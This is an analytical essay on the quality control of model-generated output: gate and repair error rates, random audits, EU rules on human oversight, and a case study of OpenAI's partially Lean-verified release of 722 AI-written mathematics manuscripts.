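The comparison changes considerably if the operator misses some errors. Suppose the operator recognises 70% of wrong items and releases every held item that looks right. About 125 of the 200 held items are wrong, so the operator releases 75 correct items and 37 wrong ones. If L is more than twice V, this does more harm than leaving all 200 in quarantine. Among repaired items, the same operator stops 30 wrong ones instead of 43, which is less useful but does no harm, because those items would have been released anyway.

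With L = 3V, a reasonable month's review might cover 100 first-pass items, 170 repaired items, 20 randomly chosen held items and 10 planted errors. A perfect reader would find about 2 wrong first-pass items and 37 wrong repaired ones. If L is close to V, most of the 170 should go to the quarantine instead.

Choosing answers to review by severity can also leave more errors exposed. In a further test by Park and colleagues, a reviewer could read 20% of the answers. When the ranking combined risk with how easily the reviewer could correct an answer, 60.0% of the wrong answers stayed exposed. Adding the harm of each error to the ranking raised this to 66.7%, because the reviewer spent some readings on serious errors that they could not correct from the evidence. This increase disappears if the operator can withhold answers they can't correct.

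### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the results of halving and doubling each failure rate in turn, so that the assumptions can be compared fairly. With the example's original rates, the system releases 378 wrong items, or 3.9% of releases.

| Failure rate in the example | Wrong items released if halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Items generated wrong, 10% | 199 (2.0%) | 736 (7.9%) |
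| Wrong items that the second run misses, 40% | 289 (3.0%) | 556 (5.7%) |
| Wrong items that the first run misses, 20% | 298 (3.1%) | 538 (5.6%) |
| Wrong items that repair fails to correct, 50% | 298 (3.1%) | 538 (5.7%) |
| Correct items that repair breaks, 10% | 369 (3.9%) | 396 (4.1%) |
| False alarms at the first run, 5% | 369 (3.8%) | 396 (4.2%) |
| False alarms at the second run, 20% | 378 (3.9%) | 378 (4.0%) |

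The quality of the model matters most. The second run of the gate matters slightly more than the first, although it handles an eighth as many items. Operators are also least likely to know how well the second run performs, because people normally measure gates on fresh output. As with a single gate, false alarms mainly cause good items to be held. Doubling false alarms at the second run raises the number of held items from 428 to 589.

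Regressions add few errors here because only 450 correct items enter repair. If the gate raised many more false alarms, regressions would rank higher in the table.

The rates don't vary independently, because a more detailed finding can raise a while lowering s₂. If a rose from 50% to 60% while s₂ fell from 60% to 40%, the repair step would fix 80 more items but release 219 wrong ones instead of 178. An operator who changes the repair request therefore has to reread a sample of what the step releases, because the pass rate can rise both when the step fixes more items and when it releases more wrong ones.

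### What kinds of error are left

The 378 wrong items are not a random selection of the model's mistakes. Some are errors missed by a gate that catches most others of the same type. The rest fall into groups that need different remedies.

Some errors get through because no gate tests for them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong items omit a condition the customer needed, such as the rule that sale goods can't be returned, and no check covers such omissions. All 100 pass on the first run. The gate still detects 80% of the wrong items overall, but it detects none of the omissions and 89% of the rest. Improving the existing checks can remove at most the other 100 misses.

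The fixed checks of Vaccarino and colleagues also mainly miss omissions, although on logic problems they raised a serious finding on 95.3% of the wrong specifications. With one of the weaker models, a rival method, Draft-and-Prune, scored 70.3% against their 64.8% on one set of problems. Draft-and-Prune has the model plan the logical structure in ordinary language before writing any code, which prevents misreadings that no later check would have caught. For errors of this kind, changing how the model writes the item may therefore help more than adding a gate.

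Other errors pass because the generator and the judge make the same mistake. If the policy gives customers "30 days from receipt" and both models take that to mean the date on the receipt, the judge checks the return period and approves the wrong one. Vaccarino and colleagues point out that a reviewing model without a reference answer has to infer errors from the same problem statement and output that produced them. The repair model works from that material too, so it can introduce the shared mistake into a correct reply. A lookup in a table of worked dates would catch the mistake, and a reader who knows the shop might too.

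A single fault can also spoil many items at once. Vaccarino and colleagues found that two defects in how Planetarium, a public collection of planning problems, turned stored problems into text made 3,086 of the 6,172 problems in one family inconsistent with their reference answers. Correcting the text removed 90% of Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent failures on that family and 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Most of the answers counted as errors had been right for the text the models received, so the error count made the models look weaker than they were. Errors like these are the easiest to find by sampling, because they are so common, and take the least work to correct.

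Random sampling is unlikely to find rare, severe errors. Suppose 2 of the 378 wrong replies contain another customer's address. A random sample of 100 released items has a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and an operator who reads 100 a month would wait about four years on average to see one. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a disclosed address does 1,000, those two replies account for 84% of the month's harm.

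Disclosures also change the result of the stopping rule. An operator who bases L, the average loss per wrong item, on a typical error may put it at about V and conclude that a second repair attempt is worthwhile. With the two disclosures included, L is 6.3V if disclosures are as common among repaired items as elsewhere, which is well above the limit for releasing any repaired item unread. It is better to catch disclosures separately so that they no longer count toward the average. A lookup can stop any reply containing an address that doesn't belong to the recipient, and even a high false alarm rate is tolerable when few correct replies contain an address.

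### An expected number and a worst case

The formulas give the expected number of errors, which is the average over many months. If each item is wrong or right independently of the others, the number of wrong items released would lie between about 340 and 415 in 95% of months.

Shared faults break that assumption without changing the average. Suppose independent errors account for 278 wrong items a month, and there is a 5% chance each month that a bad table entry lets 2,000 more through the gate. The expected number is still 278 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 378, but users receive about 278 wrong items in 19 months out of 20 and about 2,280 in the other one. The chance of at least one month with the larger number in a year is 46%.

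An operator can measure a very low release error rate for six months and still learn almost nothing about how many errors a bad month could bring. That depends on how many items can share a fault before anyone looks, which the operator controls directly. After a change to the returns table, for example, the system can release the first 100 replies that use the new entry and hold the rest until the operator has read five of those 100. Reading five will usually reveal a fault that spoils every reply, and the fault will have reached 100 customers instead of 2,000. These readings limit the errors in a bad month, though they do little to reduce the expected number in a normal one.

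### When the remaining errors are acceptable

The stopping rule adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same person. At L = 3V, it allows the release of a batch in which four customers get a right answer and one gets a wrong answer, but the four customers' gains do not compensate the fifth. A positive total is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to justify releasing items unread.

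Accepting the remaining errors is easiest to defend when the person affected can undo the consequences. The shop can make some errors reversible by honouring its replies. If a reply gives 60 days for returns instead of 30, the shop accepts the coat on day 50 and bears the cost. Honouring replies doesn't help when the stated period is too short. A customer who wrongly reads that she has 14 days may give the coat away on day 15 and never complain, so nobody learns of the mistake. The two errors look equally bad in an audit sample, even though the shop can reverse only the first.

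The operator also has to be able to correct errors after discovering them. This requires the record of dependencies and a way to reach the people who received the items. The publisher of an online encyclopedia can correct an error for all future readers, but the publisher of a printed one can't, and neither can a company whose database other firms have already copied.

Readers should know that a model wrote the item and no person has read it, and they should have an easy way to report a mistake. A label with this information is weak protection by itself, since participants in Jain and colleagues' experiments had read warnings and still followed wrong verdicts. It helps most when the reader can check the item quickly, for instance through a link to the returns policy.

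Finally, the harm must be low in the worst case as well as on average, including when every item with the same source is wrong. The operator should set the highest acceptable release error rate before measuring, then compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval, adjusted for missed errors.

A draft description of a jumper can meet all these conditions, but a medicine dose, the deletion of someone's records or a refusal of credit can't, because the harm may be serious and happen before anyone notices. The operator should read every such item before release, even if the release error rate is low, and the system should produce no more of them than the operator can read.

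### What EU law requires, and from when

For some uses, the law limits the operator's choice. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and education among the areas covered. That list includes a system that ranks job applicants but not one that writes replies about returning a coat.

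The Act's provision on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

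The article doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A lone operator can't comply with that rule. Sampling may also be inadequate for other uses, because overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". For example, an overseer who first sees a ranking after the employer has rejected the applicant can do little to override it.

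*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the article for requiring providers to make overseers aware of over-reliance without adequately addressing its causes in design and context. The experiments on warnings support that criticism.

Two neighbouring articles fit this design more closely. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and overall, and requires providers to test against thresholds set in advance. A low average error rate is therefore not enough if a rare error is unacceptable. The Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, who use a system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. An operator who builds a high-risk system for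 their own use may count as both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500, and may well cover automated customer replies.

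Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, such decisions are allowed with the person's express consent, when necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises them. Safeguards must then be in place, which may include the right to have a human intervene.

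Article 22 applies to each decision individually, so having a person read 3% of credit refusals does not satisfy it for the other 97%. If a quarantined application expires unread and the applicant is treated as refused, that refusal is also automated, and an operator covered by Article 22 would need a person to decide instead.

The European Commission had proposed changing Article 22, but the member states' governments seem to have dropped the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text apparently removed the change. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no such change in the position the governments later adopted. Negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules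 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing text still applies.

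## A release checked only in part: OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The rates in the running example are invented, but a real release had several of the same parts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not yet made public. OpenAI is a company, not one person, but it too had more output than it had checked.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Choosing results for their significance does not remove errors. The manuscripts belong to 372 families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Dent (2026)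 reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

### How much of the release Lean had checked

OpenAI also published proofs for the Lean proof checker with part of the release. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post of 12 November on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, cites OpenAI's repository and reports that 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The gap probably comes from what is counted, since the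 later figure is lower even though OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs.

A paper can have Lean code that leaves out its main result. According to the Xena Project post, OpenAI supplied code for 290 theorems, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 for which it does, or 35% of the 722 manuscripts if each theorem belongs to a different one. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a manuscript could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

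### What a Lean proof settles

The post lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code before calling a theorem proved. The first is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, which Lean cannot check. In the post's example, a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows a, b and c to all be 0 in aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice that. But some formal statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

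The second question is whether the code compiles, and a lack of hardware can make that hard to check. When Anthropic asked the author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Running the check required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores, and few lone operators have such a machine.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the other two questions: whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel (the core program that checks the proof) agrees. The axioms matter because someone could add the desired result as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A second kernel guards against bugs in the first.

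The website Artificial Wasteland applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. In this case, as with OpenAI's 38 theorems, Lean had checked the proofs correctly and the problems were in the text that people read.

A manuscript can also contain a different proof from the one Lean has checked. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem stands, but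 people read and build on the manuscript, and a Lean proof of the same theorem doesn't show that the manuscript's argument works.

By mid-November, nobody had systematically asked the four questions about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The post's author knew of no reason to expect failures. Anyone with the time and a large enough computer can do the work.

### Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions

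On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation.

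The quarantine rule for dependent items would have held back the two later manuscripts until the first passed a check. But that rule needs a complete record of which items depend on which others, and OpenAI was still clarifying dependencies after the release.

Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's November article, citing *Scientific American*, says experts detected the error but doesn't name them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* credits researchers in one paragraph and OpenAI in another. The accounts could both be true if an outsider's message prompted the audit or if the experts worked for OpenAI. The company was in the best position to know, but it has an interest in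 having found its own mistake. If its account is right, holding the release for one more day might have kept all three manuscripts from being published.

### Which parts of the design OpenAI used

OpenAI checked under half of the results with Lean, its one strong gate. A cautious design would have held back the rest, but OpenAI released their manuscripts with a warning that some results without Lean proofs might have problems.

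OpenAI made repairs after releasing the manuscripts. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, according to The Free Press Journal, and it has promised to withdraw whatever it can't fix. A mathematician who has already used a result can see exactly what changed, but only if they go back and look.

Two months earlier, in August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean versions, as Willison notes in *1st August 2026* (2026). A spokesperson then said that the company took responsibility for their correctness, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI made no such promise for the 722 manuscripts.

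OpenAI left much of the reading to outsiders, who had trouble deciding where to start. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the guide to the release was about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through the full list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant. One of the seven had a formal verification.

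Buzzard was judging relevance, so his count doesn't measure the error rate, but it does show how much sorting a specialist has to do before testing a single proof. Seven manuscripts are too few to show that Lean had covered a smaller share of the results that matter, even though one in seven is well below 42%. If 42% of all results had Lean versions, seven drawn at random would include at most one with a Lean version about 13% of the time, and Buzzard didn't draw these at random.

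A second model can't easily take over this reading. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The model may have caught a real error or raised a false alarm. A model that couldn't have found a proof itself may well reject it for being surprising.

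### Why seventeen changes don't give an error rate

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. The 17 weren't a random sample, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of the share that was wrong. The true share could be higher, because readers had had only a day or two with hundreds of long technical papers, or lower, because some of the 14 revisions may have changed only wording or a citation.

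The figure also mixes manuscripts that Lean had checked with those it hadn't. If 45% came with some Lean code, about 397 had none, and the three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.8% of those. The Xena Project post still counted only three retractions on 12 November, five weeks after the release. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the 397 anyone had read carefully, and nobody has counted. Assuming readers recognise 70% of the wrong manuscripts they read, three known errors would imply an error rate of about 1% if they had read all 397, but about 14% if they had read 30. These estimates ignore that readers choose what to read.

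Experts expect more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch much the same. These are informed guesses, whereas a random audit could have estimated the error rate from data.

### What a random audit would have shown

Suppose OpenAI had drawn 40 of the 397 manuscripts at random and paid specialists to check them before the release. If the specialists had found no errors, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 397, or about 7%, were wrong. That limit would have been about 10% if the specialists caught only 70% of the errors. If they had found two wrong manuscripts, the best estimate would have been 20 wrong manuscripts among the 397, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 64.

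An interval from 3 to 64 is wide, but it gives much more information than anyone has now. Readers would have known from it whether the warning covered a few slips or one manuscript in six.

A random sample also includes manuscripts that no volunteer would choose to check. Outside readers start with famous problems and their own fields, so an error in an obscure result could go unnoticed for years, until someone builds on it.

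Checking 40 research papers is a lot of work, since each may take days or weeks. But OpenAI has said it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding results like these, so it could presumably have paid for an audit too.

The manuscripts with Lean code need a different audit that takes less work, in which someone compares the formal statement with the paper's main theorem. Based on the Xena Project's count of 38 in 290, about 13% would probably fail. The main theorems in those papers may still be true, but Lean hasn't checked them.

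### Whether OpenAI should have waited

Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first, given how sceptical many mathematicians are of AI. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Others complained about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop. A senior colleague of Lee's couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and said he would have rejected it straight away as a journal referee. A paper like that wastes a specialist's time even if every step is correct, and the release error rate doesn't include that loss.

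OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, not finished papers, and says it will keep correcting them. It had also consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which had urged AI companies to publish their results promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Someone who has spent years on a problem would surely want to know about a possible solution, even an unchecked one. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release day began a new era for mathematics.

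The panel's advice only partly supports OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the panel had also asked companies to disclose the model and the prompts, and to supply formal proofs as far as possible. OpenAI published neither the model's name nor the prompts. The panel added that its involvement did not validate the results.

On balance, releasing the unchecked manuscripts seems defensible. Their readers are mostly experts who know that a proof needs checking, and OpenAI can withdraw a wrong manuscript in a day. If a wrong manuscript does about as much harm as a correct one does good, the stopping rule allows release as long as fewer than half are wrong, and Sutherland expects the share to be well below that. But mathematicians have to spend their time finding the wrong results, even though much of the credit for the correct ones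 goes to OpenAI.

Waiting for Lean proofs would have delayed more than half of the release for an unknown time. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

OpenAI could have met most of Townsend's objection without delaying the release. It could have labeled each manuscript to show whether Lean had checked its main theorem, only a lesser result or nothing, and listed the other manuscripts that each one relied on. Readers could then have started with the 250 or so manuscripts whose main theorem Lean had checked, and treated the three linked manuscripts as one unchecked argument.
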